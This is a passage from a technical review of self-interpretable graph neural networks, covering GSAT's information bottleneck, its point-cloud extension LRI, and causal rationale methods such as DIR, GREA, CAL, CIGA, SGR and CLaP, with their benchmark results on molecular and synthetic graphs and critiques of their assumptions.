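| Edge probability $p$ | Penalty at $r=0.7$ | Penalty at $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

The penalty is smallest at $p = r$, which *i-WiViG* (2025) also notes in applying GSAT to graphs of image windows. At $r = 0.7$, the penalty for certainly deleting an edge is more than three times the penalty for certainly keeping it. An edge that makes no difference to the prediction therefore settles at 0.7 rather than 0.

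A short calculation shows what happens to the other edges. Treat the draw as a true coin flip, and suppose that keeping an edge lowers the prediction loss by $\Delta$ on average. The best $p$ then satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{r}{1-r} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

Miao and colleagues set $\beta$ to one divided by the number of edges, which is 0.1 for a molecule with ten bonds. With $r = 0.7$, a useful edge with $\Delta = 0.1$ gets $p = 0.86$, and one with $\Delta = 0.3$ gets $p = 0.98$. An edge's $p$ falls below 0.7 only if the edge makes predictions worse. For example, $\Delta = -0.1$ gives $p = 0.46$.

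A cutoff at one half would therefore keep nearly the whole molecule. Miao and colleagues instead rank the edges by $p$ and keep the top ones. GSAT does not fix the size of the rationale during training, so the user chooses afterwards how many edges to keep. The figures Miao and colleagues published rescale each graph's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A molecule whose scores run from 0.70 to 0.72 then looks as sharply divided as one whose scores run from 0.1 to 0.99.

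GSAT sets no fixed limit on the size of a rationale, which Miao and colleagues present as an advantage of the bottleneck, but its penalty does favour small ones. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, point out that fully trained scores saturate at $r$ and 1. Each selected edge then adds $\log\frac{1}{r}$ to the penalty, so the penalty is proportional to the number of selected edges. They prove that, with a perfect predictor and fully saturated scores, the objective is lowest when the rationale is the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction.

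Information can still get through when the penalty is zero. If each of the ten bonds in 4-chloronitrobenzene is kept with probability 0.7, an average of seven survive each draw, and the three bonds of the nitro group all survive together about a third of the time. Over many passes, the predictor receives most of the molecule. GSAT therefore makes unneeded parts unreliable but doesn't hide them. This matters for any claim that GSAT excludes shortcuts, including the theorem that Miao and colleagues prove under strong assumptions.

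Training starts with even less noise, so the predictor can learn from nearly complete graphs before the selector has to choose. The value of $r$ begins at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 every ten passes through the data, until it reaches 0.5 for Mutag and BA-2Motifs and 0.7 for the other datasets.

### Agreement with the expected subgraphs

Miao and colleagues compared GSAT's edge rankings with the expected rationales, again by ROC-AUC. Besides Mutag and BA-2Motifs, they used MNIST-75sp, in which each graph is an image of a handwritten digit cut into small patches, and the expected rationale is the patches that contain part of the digit. The size of this rationale varies between images. The comparison included GraphMask, a third post-hoc method, and DIR, which Wu and colleagues introduced with Spurious-Motif. They ran each method with ten random seeds, except the 2020 bottleneck, which they ran with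 five because it was slow. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Method | Mutag | BA-2Motifs | MNIST-75sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 59.0 ± 2.0 |
| PGExplainer | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 69.3 ± 4.3 |
| GraphMask | 62.2 ± 9.0 | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 73.1 ± 6.4 |
| 2020 bottleneck | 91.0 ± 6.6 | 86.1 ± 28.4 | 51.2 ± 5.1 |
| DIR | 64.4 ± 28.8 | 82.8 ± 11.0 | 32.4 ± 9.4 |
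| GSAT | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 83.4 ± 1.0 |

GSAT has the highest mean on all three datasets and by far the smallest spread. The result held up when *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) reran GSAT as a baseline for a competing model and got 99.4 on Mutag, 98.9 on BA-2Motifs and 80.5 on MNIST-75sp.

GSAT's lead over the post-hoc methods on Mutag depends partly on when training stops. PGExplainer and GraphMask ranked the nitro and amine groups well during their first five to ten passes through the data, but their rankings then got much worse while their training loss kept falling. Miao and colleagues scored the post-hoc methods after the last pass, but scored GSAT at the pass with the best validation predictions. They argue that a user without marked rationales would have no trustworthy signal for stopping early, which is true. Still,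 the post-hoc methods were scored close to their worst. GSAT's lead over PGExplainer is 39 points in this comparison, but 12 points against 87.3, the best figure Luo and colleagues had reported for PGExplainer on Mutag.

ROC-AUC suits GSAT because it depends only on the order of the edge scores, not their values. A ROC-AUC of 99.6 means that the marked edges almost always rank above the others. It does not help a user decide where the rationale ends, and it measures only plausibility. A stable average ROC-AUC also does not guarantee that the explanations are stable. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, by Tai, Zhong and colleagues, finds that models of this kind give inconsistent explanations when trained from different seeds.

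Miao and colleagues also made a set of graphs that each contain two or three houses, with the number of houses as the label. In the examples they show, GSAT gives high scores to all the houses, even though the houses do not touch. They present these examples only as pictures, without numerical results.

### Removing the randomness or the penalty

To test how much the random draws and the penalty each contribute to GSAT's performance, Miao and colleagues removed one or both. Without the draws, an edge's weight is $p$. They ran these tests on Spurious-Motif, using a two-layer network called GIN. In the table, agreement is the ROC-AUC of the edge ranking, and accuracy is the share of correct predictions, where guessing gives 33%.

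| Version | Agreement, $b=0.5$ | Agreement, $b=0.9$ | Accuracy, $b=0.5$ | Accuracy, $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 79.8 | 72.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 |
| No penalty | 66.0 | 66.3 | 46.0 | 49.8 |
| No randomness | 59.6 | 55.3 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| Neither | 63.4 | 66.2 | 43.4 | 42.3 |

Keeping the penalty but removing the randomness gives the worst result in every column, worse than removing both. A simple explanation is that without random weights, the selector can set every edge to $r$ and incur no penalty, and the predictor can undo the scaling, as with any soft mask. The penalty then pulls the scores together without making any edge unreliable, leaving little to put them in a meaningful order.

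The benefit of the penalty is less clear. Without it, agreement at $b = 0.5$ dropped by 14 points and varied by 11 points between seeds. At $b = 0.9$, however, the version without the penalty was more accurate than full GSAT, though only by about one standard deviation. With PNA, a four-layer network that combines messages in several ways, removing either part lowered agreement at $b = 0.5$ by only 1 to 4 points but lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points.

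The third comparison replaced the information penalty with the more common penalty on the sum of all edge probabilities, which pushes every probability towards 0. The information penalty did consistently better on Spurious-Motif, even after a search over the strength of the alternative. GSAT got worse or less stable as $r$ approached 0, and did best with $r$ between 0.5 and 0.9. This fits the formula, which at $r = 0.1$ gives a penalty of 2.3 nats for keeping an edge with certainty and 0.1 nats for deleting it. The penalty is therefore largest for the edges that the predictor needs.

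### Starting from a trained network

GSAT can also start from an ordinary network already trained on whole graphs. That network's weights initialize the shared graph network, and training continues with the full GSAT objective. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the result explains the new model rather than the original one, because the predictor's weights keep changing during this training.

Miao and colleagues write that this variant often gives better rationales than training from scratch. Most of the support comes from Spurious-Motif, where agreement rose at every setting, although prediction accuracy fell with GIN. Results elsewhere were mixed. The score fell from 99.6 to 97.8 on Mutag and from 98.7 to 97.4 on BA-2Motifs, and with PNA it fell by 3 to 5 points on both. On MNIST-75sp it stayed about the same with GIN and rose from 84.7 to 88.5 with PNA. A trained network is a usable starting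 point, but these results give no general reason to prefer it.

### Atoms as points in space

A list of bonds leaves out a molecule's shape, which can determine whether a drug fits its target. *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection* (Miao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) extends GSAT to point clouds, which are sets of points with coordinates in space. Each point is an atom in a small molecule or an amino acid in a protein. The model connects every point to its nearest neighbours and runs message passing on the resulting graph. The method, LRI, has two versions, which test different things about a point.

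LRI-Bernoulli tests whether a point's presence matters. It assigns each point a probability of being kept, samples which points stay, and applies the same penalty as GSAT. Dropping a point also removes its features, so they do not reach the pooling step as they do in GSAT.

LRI-Gaussian asks whether the point's location matters. The selector outputs a $3\times3$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for each point, which describes how far to move the point at random and in which directions. The model moves the points and then works out the nearest neighbours again, because the old graph would reveal the original positions. Since a change of neighbours has no gradient, each connection also gets a weight that shrinks with distance. The penalty is the divergence between this noise and a reference noise with variance $\sigma$ in every direction. If the noise has equal variance $s$ in all directions, it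 comes to

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\Big(\frac{s}{\sigma} - 1 - \log\frac{s}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This KL divergence is zero when $s = \sigma$, 2.1 nats when $s^2 = \sigma^2/10$, and infinite when the point does not move. Training therefore keeps some noise in every position but reduces it where the prediction depends on the exact position, so a small determinant of $\Sigma$ indicates an important location.

Two of the four test sets involve molecules. SynMol contains 8,663 molecules from ZINC, and a molecule counts as positive if it has both a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen) and an unbranched alkane. The atoms of these groups are the expected rationale. Over five seeds and three underlying networks, LRI-Gaussian's agreement with this rationale averaged between 95% and 99%, and LRI-Bernoulli's between 91% and 96%. Post-hoc methods adapted from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer ranged from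 25% to 90%, with standard deviations of up to 40 points. Miao and colleagues chose the settings by prediction quality alone, as a chemist without marked atoms would have to.

Location noise works best here, even though the label depends only on which groups are present. The models receive no bonds, so distances are their only evidence of which atoms belong together. When neighbours were not recomputed, LRI-Gaussian's scores dropped by up to 23% on SynMol and up to 49% on one of the physics datasets.

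PLBind is closer to real drug discovery, and the results are much weaker. It has 10,891 pairs of a protein and a small molecule, and the model predicts whether they bind strongly. The expected rationale is the binding site, meaning the amino acids within 15 ångströms of the small molecule or in direct contact with it. LRI-Bernoulli's agreement with the binding site was only 55% to 60%, and LRI-Gaussian's was 50% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. LRI-Bernoulli did better on its twenty highest-scoring amino acids, of which 68% to 73% lay in the binding site, compared with 45% by chance. Miao and colleagues suggest that only part of the site decides how strongly the molecule binds. The results are consistent with that, but also with a model that relies partly on amino acids elsewhere in the protein, and we can't use a plausibility score to distinguish between these explanations.

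In one physics dataset, the points are detector hits from particle collisions, and the model predicts whether a Z boson decayed into two muons. A muon follows a curved path in a magnetic field. Moving a hit along the path should barely affect the prediction, while moving it sideways should matter, so the longest axis of the learned noise should point along the path. At a field of 2 tesla, it did so to within 5 degrees on average, even though the model wasn't trained on directions, compared with 23 degrees for a gradient-based method and 45 for a random guess. LRI also helped when test events had more particle tracks than training events. After training on events with 10 tracks, both versions scored about 90% on events with 50, against 86% for ordinary training.

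### Successors

Most later models keep GSAT's penalty and change other parts of the method. GSAT makes one prediction from one weighted graph, while Chen and colleagues' model, GMT, draws several subgraphs and averages the predictions. In their tests, this raised agreement from 80.5 to 86.5 on MNIST-75sp and from 98.9 to 99.6 on BA-2Motifs. On SynMol, GMT reached 93.9, compared with 89.2 for LRI-Bernoulli, and a simpler variant that uses the weights in only one round of message passing reached 96.2. The best score on PLBind was only 60. Bhattacharya, Shankar and colleagues (2025) argue in *MetaGMT* that GMT remains vulnerable to explanations based on false correlations, and they add a second level of optimization to counter them.

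Xin, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that GSAT, GMT and DIR all assume that graphs with the same label have nearly the same rationale. Molecules can have the same biological activity because of different groups, such as an aromatic ring in one and a sulfonamide group in another. Their model, TopInG, replaces the information penalty with a topological one. It rebuilds the graph one edge at a time, from the highest-scoring edge to the lowest, and records when separate pieces appear and merge and when cycles close. Training makes this record as different as possible between the rationale and the complement. Xin and colleagues found that the earlier models struggled on synthetic graphs whose rationales vary within a class, while TopInG did not. It is less clear whether topology separates functional groups equally well, since many of them, such as the nitro group, are small and contain no cycle.

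In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the selector of a trained GSAT model several times without changing the model. In each round, the selector scores the graph weighted by the previous round's scores, and the new scores are multiplied by the old ones. If an unneeded edge scores 0.7 every time, its weight falls to 0.49 after two rounds and 0.24 after four, while an edge that scores 0.99 still has a weight of 0.96. Repetition pushes the edges that GSAT leaves near $r$ towards 0. When the researchers replaced the old scores with the new ones instead of multiplying them, the consistent gains disappeared. An optional second stage trains the model briefly so that its scores agree from round to round.

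The gains are clearest on Spurious-Motif, the benchmark that Cai and colleagues set out to improve. On Mutag, prediction accuracy with GIN was 91.4% for GSAT, 91.6% with repetition and 92.4% with the extra training. On molbace, a smaller set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit an enzyme, the score fell from 73.8 for GSAT to 68.3 with repetition and 61.8 with the extra training. The reported jump from 77.6 to 96.9 on Molhiv is more likely to come from a change of measure than from weaker reliance on shortcuts, the explanation Cai and colleagues give. The table labels its figures as accuracy, while the text describes those for Molhiv as ROC-AUC. Only about one in thirty Molhiv compounds is active, so a model that classified every compound as inactive would be about 97% accurate.

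## Causal rationales: replacing the rest of the graph

The bottleneck models, including GSAT, keep whatever predicts the label using little information, and a shortcut can do this just as well as the real cause. Another group of methods, most of them from 2022, tries to tell the two apart by replacing the rest of the graph. If a subgraph determines the label, attaching it to the rest of a different graph should leave the label unchanged. During training, most of these models therefore combine each rationale with complements from other graphs and learn to predict the same label for every combination.

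### A causal model of graphs and labels

Wu and colleagues, whose model DIR started this line of work, assume that every graph $G$ consists of a causal part $C$ and a remainder $S$. The causal part alone determines the label $Y$, so once $C$ is known, $S$ gives no further information about $Y$. In Spurious-Motif, $C$ is the motif and $S$ is the base. In a mutagenic molecule, $C$ might be a nitro group and $S$ the carbon skeleton.

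$S$ can still correlate with the label, because $C$ and $S$ may occur together more often than they would by chance. One possible reason is that $C$ influences $S$, as in Spurious-Motif, where the motif sets the odds of each base. The other is that both have a common cause, such as a laboratory that tends to put certain groups on certain scaffolds. Wu and colleagues leave out the case in which $S$ influences $C$. In that case, changing $S$ would also change $C$, and even the true rule might have a different error rate for each $S$.

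The methods depend on the difference between observing $S$ and setting it. Suppose $b = 0.9$ and houses usually come with trees. Then 90% of the training graphs with a tree base contain a house. But if someone replaced the base of every training graph with a tree, only a third would contain a house, because the three motifs are equally common. In causal notation, the first number is $P(\text{house} \mid S = \text{tree})$ and the second is $P(\text{house} \mid do(S = \text{tree}))$.

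Earlier methods for avoiding shortcuts needed training data sorted into environments, meaning conditions under which researchers gathered the data, such as different assays. A correlation that changed between environments was probably a shortcut. DIR needs no such sorting, because it treats each replacement $s$ as an environment of its own. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda\,\text{Var}_s[R_s],$$

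where $R_s$, the risk, is the average prediction loss when every graph has the remainder $s$. The first term asks for low loss on average, and the second asks for the same loss whatever the remainder.

All of this assumes that the graph can be split into $C$ and $S$. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample in which each graph contains several copies of one motif. The label is the type of motif, and the shortcut is whether the copies form a line or a ring. No choice of edges separates the motifs from their arrangement.

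### One training step of DIR

1. A graph network gives each node a vector $z_i$. The score of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $\text{sigmoid}(z_i \cdot z_j)$.
2. In each graph, a fixed share $r$ of the edges, those with the highest scores, becomes the rationale. The other edges become the complement.
3. A second graph network runs on each rationale and each complement separately and pools each into one vector.
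4. One classifier turns the rationale's vector into a score for each class, $\hat y_c$. Another does the same for the complement's vector, giving $\hat y_s$.
5. The model collects the complements in a bank and pairs each of them with every rationale in the batch. The joint scores of a pair are $\hat y_c \odot \text{sigmoid}(\hat y_s)$, where $\odot$ means multiplying class by class.
6. For each complement, the average loss of the joint predictions, measured against the labels of the graphs that supplied the rationales, is $R_s$. The mean of these risks plus $\lambda$ times their variance trains the selector, the second network and the rationale's classifier.
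7. The complement's classifier learns separately to predict each graph's label from that graph's own complement. This loss changes nothing else in the model.

DIR performs the swap on representations, by combining class scores computed from each part's separate vector, and never builds a graph with a new base. After training, it drops the complement branch and predicts from $\hat y_c$ alone.

The user has to choose $r$. Wu and colleagues would prefer the smallest subgraph that meets their conditions, but finding it can take exponential time, so they fix the share at 0.25 for Spurious-Motif and 0.8 for Molhiv. These shares are large. At $r = 0.8$, the rationale of 4-chloronitrobenzene must contain eight of its ten bonds, although the nitro group and its link to the ring account for only three. The average Spurious-Motif test graph has 131 edges, of which $r = 0.25$ keeps about 33. A house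 motif has only six, so most of the rationale must come from the base graph. Wu and colleagues score only the rationale's five highest-ranked edges.

### A house with two bases

Suppose the selector picks a house, and the rationale's classifier gives the classes cycle, house and crane the scores 1, 2 and 1. The complement's classifier has learned to associate trees with houses and wheels with cycles, so it outputs $(-2, 2, -2)$ for a tree and $(2, -2, -2)$ for a wheel. The sigmoid turns 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12, which gives the following results.

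| Complement | Joint scores (cycle, house, crane) | Probability of house | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.12, 1.76, 0.12 | 72% | 0.33 |
| Wheel | 0.88, 0.24, 0.12 | 26% | 1.33 |

With the tree, the shortcut already makes "house" more likely, so the loss is small and the rationale branch learns little from this pair. With the wheel, the loss is large, and training raises the rationale's score for "house" until it outweighs the wheel's effect. A score of 20 instead of 2, for example, would bring the probability of "house" with the wheel to 75%. Wu and colleagues explain the multiplication in this way, but their explanation holds only for positive scores. If the rationale's score for "cycle" were −1, the wheel would multiply it by 0.88 rather than 0.12 because it favours "cycle", and this would make "cycle" less likely.

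The variance term compares values of $R_s$, each of which is an average over all the rationales in the batch, so the gap between 0.33 and 1.33 can average out. Suppose the batch holds one house, one cycle and one crane, each with a score of 2 for its own class and 1 for the others. The tree gives losses of 0.33 for the house and 1.33 for each of the other two, while the wheel gives 0.33 for the cycle and 1.33 for each of the other two. Both averages are 1.00, so the variance is zero, even though every prediction depends heavily on which complement is swapped in. In balanced data, the objective must therefore rely mostly on the mean risk to discourage this dependence, while the variance term mainly penalizes complements that are harder than others for the batch as a whole.

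The variance term may still help in practice. Without it, accuracy on the digit graphs of MNIST-75sp fell from 20.4% to 17.7%, though the standard deviation of the lower figure was 4.2 points.

The swap also changes only what the selector left out of the rationale, so if the selector includes the tree, the tree stays in every pair.

### Two phases of training

Wu and colleagues found that the variance of the risks rises and then falls almost to zero during training. The share of correct edges among the top five climbs steeply while the variance rises, then grows only slowly as it falls. They also plotted the rationales' vectors at the start, middle and end of training, and the middle and end looked very similar. They conclude that the selector learns most in the first phase, which they call adaption, while the predictor adjusts to each new choice. In the second phase, fitting, the rationales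 barely change and the predictor consolidates how it uses them. If that is right, a selector that settles on the wrong subgraph early will probably keep it.

Wu and colleagues checked what the complement's classifier had learned by measuring the entropy of its predictions. On Spurious-Motif with $b = 0.9$ this was 0.53 nats, compared with 1.10 for an even guess among three classes, so the classifier's confidence came from something in the complements. On Molhiv the entropy was 0.19 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even guess between two classes, and they count this as confidence too. However, the Molhiv figure is not evidence of a shortcut, because so few Molhiv compounds are active that a classifier that output the overall active rate for every molecule would have an entropy of about 0.15 nats.

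The bank holds only complements from the training data, so a model may still fail on a new kind of complement, such as an unseen scaffold. Wu and colleagues suggest adding likely patterns from prior knowledge.

### GREA: complements as extra training data

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, use the swap mainly to get more training examples. They work partly with polymers, whose datasets are small: the one for oxygen permeability has 595 entries. Their model, GREA, gives each atom $v$ a probability $m_v$ of belonging to the rationale. A second network runs on the whole graph and gives each atom a vector $h_v$. The rationale and the complement are then two weighted sums:

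$$h_{\text{rat}} = \sum_v m_v h_v, \qquad h_{\text{comp}} = \sum_v (1 - m_v)\, h_v.$$

GREA replaces the rest of graph $i$ by adding the rationale vector of $i$ to the complement vector of another graph $j$, and trains the predictor to output the label of $i$. In a batch of 32, each rationale is combined with the complements of the 31 other graphs. GREA also trains on the rationale vector alone, which is all it uses for prediction after training. A penalty keeps the average $m_v$ near a user-set share. GREA alternates between training the selector and the predictor, and its loss has no variance term.

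DIR cuts the graph before running its second network on the pieces, whereas GREA runs the network first and cuts afterwards. GREA's order is faster and lets each atom's vector reflect its surroundings. But, as in the 2020 bottleneck method, the rationale then carries information about atoms outside it, even through every swap. In 4-chloronitrobenzene, if the chlorine is outside the rationale but the prediction depends on it through this leaked information, that dependence would survive all of GREA's replacements.

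The polymer experiments are good evidence that the swap helps prediction when data are scarce. Liu and colleagues measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in a property that the model explains. These are the results with a standard network called GCN:

| Method | Oxygen permeability | Density |
|---|---|---|
| DIR | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| DIR with GREA's swap | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| GREA without the swap | 0.46 | 0.69 |
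| GREA | 0.94 | 0.72 |

On permeability, the swap also reduced GREA's standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.02. GREA's lead over the best method without a rationale, which scored 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.06, was much smaller. Liu and colleagues attribute DIR's poor results to the way it cuts edges, which loses the atoms' context. DIR's joint score may also contribute, since multiplying by a sigmoid makes sense for class scores but not obviously for a quantity like permeability. Liu and colleagues split the polymers at random and report smaller gains on seven sets of molecules split by scaffold.

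On three polymers, GREA and DIR picked out different rationales. GREA chose non-aromatic rings and methyl groups, which are known to increase gas permeability. DIR chose double-bonded oxygens, ethers and nitrogen atoms, which are known to reduce it, and overestimated the permeability. Those overestimates are errors, but DIR's choice of atoms isn't necessarily wrong, because a group that lowers permeability can be a good reason to predict a low value.

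### CAL: attention with backdoor adjustment

Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, start from a formula in causal theory called backdoor adjustment:

$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\, P(s).$$

The formula groups the data by the value of the shortcut, takes the effect of $C$ within each group, and averages these effects, weighting each group by how common it is overall. In the running example, 90% of the houses are attached to trees, so a network learns about houses mostly from graphs with trees. The formula would instead weight trees, ladders and wheels by one third each, because they are equally common overall.

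According to the survey *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023), the formula applies when the researcher can observe variables that block every indirect path between $C$ and $Y$. It also requires positivity, which here means that every $C$ must sometimes occur with every $s$. Nobody observes $C$ or $S$ in a molecule, so Sui and colleagues' model, CAL, has to estimate both. The formula therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

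CAL gives every atom and every bond two attention weights that add up to 1, one for the rationale and one for the complement. Two separate branches turn the weighted graphs into vectors. Training then combines three losses:

- The rationale's vector should predict the label.
- The complement's vector should lead to equal probabilities for all classes.
- The rationale's vector plus the vector of a randomly chosen complement should still predict the rationale's label.

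The second loss distinguishes CAL from DIR, but it can push the selection in the wrong direction. A complement that contains a tree predicts the label in the training data, so one way to make it uninformative is to move the tree into the rationale, which the method is meant to prevent. The complement's classifier can also satisfy this loss by outputting equal probabilities for every input, in which case the loss doesn't affect the selection.

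Sui and colleagues tested CAL on synthetic graphs, each built from one of four motifs and one of two bases. When 90% of the house motifs in the training data were attached to trees, CAL raised a GCN's accuracy on unbiased test graphs from 86.0% to 93.3%. But it also raised accuracy from 90.9% to 95.1% when the training data had no bias, so more than half of the gain may have nothing to do with shortcuts. With GIN, the gain was 5.6 points with the bias and 0.2 without it, which fits much better with the explanation that CAL reduces reliance on shortcuts. Accuracy dropped sharply when they added the complements in order instead of at random, so the swap does contribute.

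The CAL paper also argues that distribution shifts must be widespread in real data, because CAL improved results on real datasets too. But on the six datasets tested by cross-validation, the gains were below 1.5 points, and the folds were not designed to create a shift. Better regularization would explain such gains equally well.

### CIGA: comparing rationales

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, do without swaps. They first distinguish two ways in which a shortcut can arise, with $E$ for the environment:

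| Model | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informative (FIIF) | $Y = f(C)$ | $S = g(C, E)$ |
| Partially informative (PIIF) | $Y = f(C)$ | $S = g(Y, E)$ |

In the first model, the shortcut follows from the cause. Spurious-Motif works this way, and so would a synthesis route that usually puts nitro groups on one kind of scaffold. In the second model, the shortcut follows from the label. This could happen if chemists found an active compound and then made many more active compounds on the same scaffold.

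The difference matters when labels are noisy. Once the predictor has $C$, $S$ adds no information about the recorded label in the first model, but it can in the second. If a motif matched the recorded label 80% of the time and the base matched it 90% of the time, a network would do better in training by using the base. CIGA rules this out by assuming $H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$, which means that graphs with the same label vary no more in their causal parts than in their shortcuts.

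CIGA's selector looks for subgraphs that graphs with the same label have in common. Take two houses, one on a tree and one on a wheel. If the rationales contain only the houses, they are alike, and any part of the base makes them less alike. CIGA measures this with a contrastive loss. For a rationale with vector $h$, another rationale with the same label and vector $\tilde h$, and $M$ rationales with other labels and vectors $h_k$, training maximizes

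$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(h, \tilde h)}}{e^{\phi(h, \tilde h)} + \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{\phi(h, h_k)}},$$

where $\phi$ measures the similarity of two vectors.

The useful pairs may be rare. When 90% of houses are attached to trees and 5% to each of the two other bases, two randomly chosen houses have the same type of base 81.5% of the time. Only the other 18.5% of pairs train the selector to leave the base out.

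CIGAv1 requires the size of the causal part as an input, because without a size limit the whole graph is also a solution. CIGAv2 removes this requirement by adding a reward when the complement predicts the label, as long as it doesn't predict it better than the rationale does. In practice, it trains on the complement's prediction loss only for graphs where the rationale's loss is no higher than the complement's. This reward favors leaving the tree in the complement, whereas CAL's second loss favors taking it out.

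Chen and colleagues prove that both versions find a model that works across environments if the process generating the graphs is invertible and each environment contributes the same number of training graphs. They also argue that the 2020 bottleneck works only under the first model and that DIR has no guarantee under either. Wu and colleagues themselves prove only that the true rule satisfies DIR's criterion, and that no other rule does if exactly one subgraph can serve as $C$.

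### Learning the shortcut first

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from shortcut*, first train a network to rely on shortcuts. They assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than real causes, so a network learns them first. They therefore train an ordinary network on whole graphs for only two to four passes through the data, then freeze it. They use its pooled vector $h_s$ to describe each graph's shortcuts.

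The main model, SGR, forms a rationale vector and a complement vector as GREA does. Training reduces the mutual information between $h_s$ and the rationale and increases it between $h_s$ and the complement. SGR estimates the first quantity with an estimator designed as an upper bound, which avoids the 2020 bottleneck's problem of minimizing a lower bound.

SGR then adds complements from other graphs, as GREA does, and compares each resulting prediction with the one from the rationale alone. It penalizes both the mean and the variance of the differences. Unlike DIR, it computes this variance for each graph separately, so the losses in the three-graph example above could not cancel out.

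The approach depends on the assumption about what networks learn first. To test it, Yue and colleagues took 3,000 balanced Spurious-Motif graphs and added 1,000 graphs with a cycle attached to a tree. After two passes through the data, the loss was close to zero on the added graphs but still well above zero on the balanced ones. This suggests that the assumption holds, but the additions also made cycles half of the training set, so a network that leaned towards answering "cycle" would also have improved on the added graphs first.

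The assumption also seems to conflict with DIR's two phases. If networks rely mostly on shortcuts early in training, DIR's selector makes its choice when that reliance is greatest. Wu and colleagues saw precision rise during that phase, which is evidence against this, although even at the end only about a quarter of the top five edges were correct.

The evidence from real molecules is indirect. On the enzyme dataset molbace, SGR did best with a shortcut network trained for three passes and got worse with longer training. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that the shortcut network had begun to learn real causes. In their comparisons, adding the shortcut network to CAL, to a later version of GREA and to two other methods improved ROC-AUC on all five molecule datasets, by 0.2 to 4.2 points.

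The SGR paper acknowledges that the method can do harm if the data contain no strong shortcut, because it may then mistake the real explanation for a shortcut. If a nitro group is both the cause of mutagenicity and the easiest thing to learn, SGR will try to remove it from the rationale. The paper recommends testing an ordinary rationale model on shifted data first and using SGR only if performance drops sharply. This test requires shifted data, and performance can drop for other reasons, such as larger test graphs.

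### Is a swapped molecule still a molecule?

In Spurious-Motif, a house motif attached to a wheel is as valid a graph as one attached to a tree. Parts of molecules are harder to recombine. A nitro group has one free bond after the cut, but a ring may have several, and nothing determines which atoms of the new complement they should connect to. Many of the possible combinations would violate valency rules, such as carbon's limit of four bonds.

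Sui and colleagues cite these rules as a reason not to edit the graph itself, and Liu and colleagues call joining parts of different molecules "scientifically and technically difficult". Both groups swap vectors instead, since two vectors can always be added. The sum doesn't have to correspond to any molecule, and in GREA it generally can't, because each part's vector still contains information about its original surroundings.

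This solves the problem of building the new molecule, but not of labeling it. All the swapping methods assume that the label stays with the rationale. This is doubtful for mutagenicity, because the evidence that the nitro group causes it comes from molecules where the group is attached to a carbon ring, and the swap would replace the ring but keep the label "mutagenic". The assumption can be false for solubility. Ethanol mixes freely with water, but decanol, which has the same OH group on a chain of ten carbons, hardly dissolves. *Context-aware Graph Causality Inference for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) makes the related criticism that most invariance methods ignore the context that functional groups provide.

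One defence of swapping complements is that the resulting examples don't need to be possible molecules. Liu and colleagues describe complements as natural noise, and training with noise can make a model rely less on the complement even if some of the labels are wrong. The polymer results support this for prediction, but they don't show that the selected atoms cause the property, because noise can improve a predictor without making its rationale correct. The defence is most convincing for properties that depend on one local group.

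### Batches as environments

Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Peeling Context from Cause for Molecular Property Prediction*, avoid the problem by not constructing environments. They object that artificial environments may not resemble real data and that most earlier methods were designed for classification. Their model, CLaP, predicts quantities such as solubility. At each layer it splits every atom's features into a causal share and a context share, and passes only the causal share to the next layer. Training makes the within-batch correlation between the causal output and the label increase from layer to layer. The context branch learns to predict the remaining error.

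Li and colleagues reason that a molecule appears with different molecules in every batch, so only a property of the molecule itself can keep a stable correlation with the label. They prove that the prediction does not depend on context if the correlation between context and label varies across batches while the correlation between the causal part and the label stays constant.

But random batches all come from the same training data. If 90% of houses are attached to trees, roughly the same share will be in every batch, so the tree will look as stable as the house. Chen and colleagues had already made this point about random environments, saying that splitting data into them amounts to little more than forming batches. The proof therefore covers only context that varies between batches, and not the most damaging shortcuts, which hold throughout the training data.

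CLaP had the lowest mean absolute error on seven of nine datasets in a comparison that included DIR and CAL. It also had more input, since it combines the molecular graph with the 3D structure. A version without the causal split had a lower error than CAL on six of the nine datasets, so the extra input probably explains part of the lead.

Li and colleagues support the explanations with examples, such as a soluble molecule whose nitro groups the model highlights. They consider this chemically sensible because nitro groups "get ionized in water". Nitro groups are polar but don't normally ionize in water, so the example supports the explanations less well than they suggest. CLaP also sums the causal and context outputs to make its final prediction, so atoms outside the highlighted part still contribute to the result, whereas DIR, GREA and CAL discard the complement when they predict.

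## When a selected subgraph excludes a shortcut

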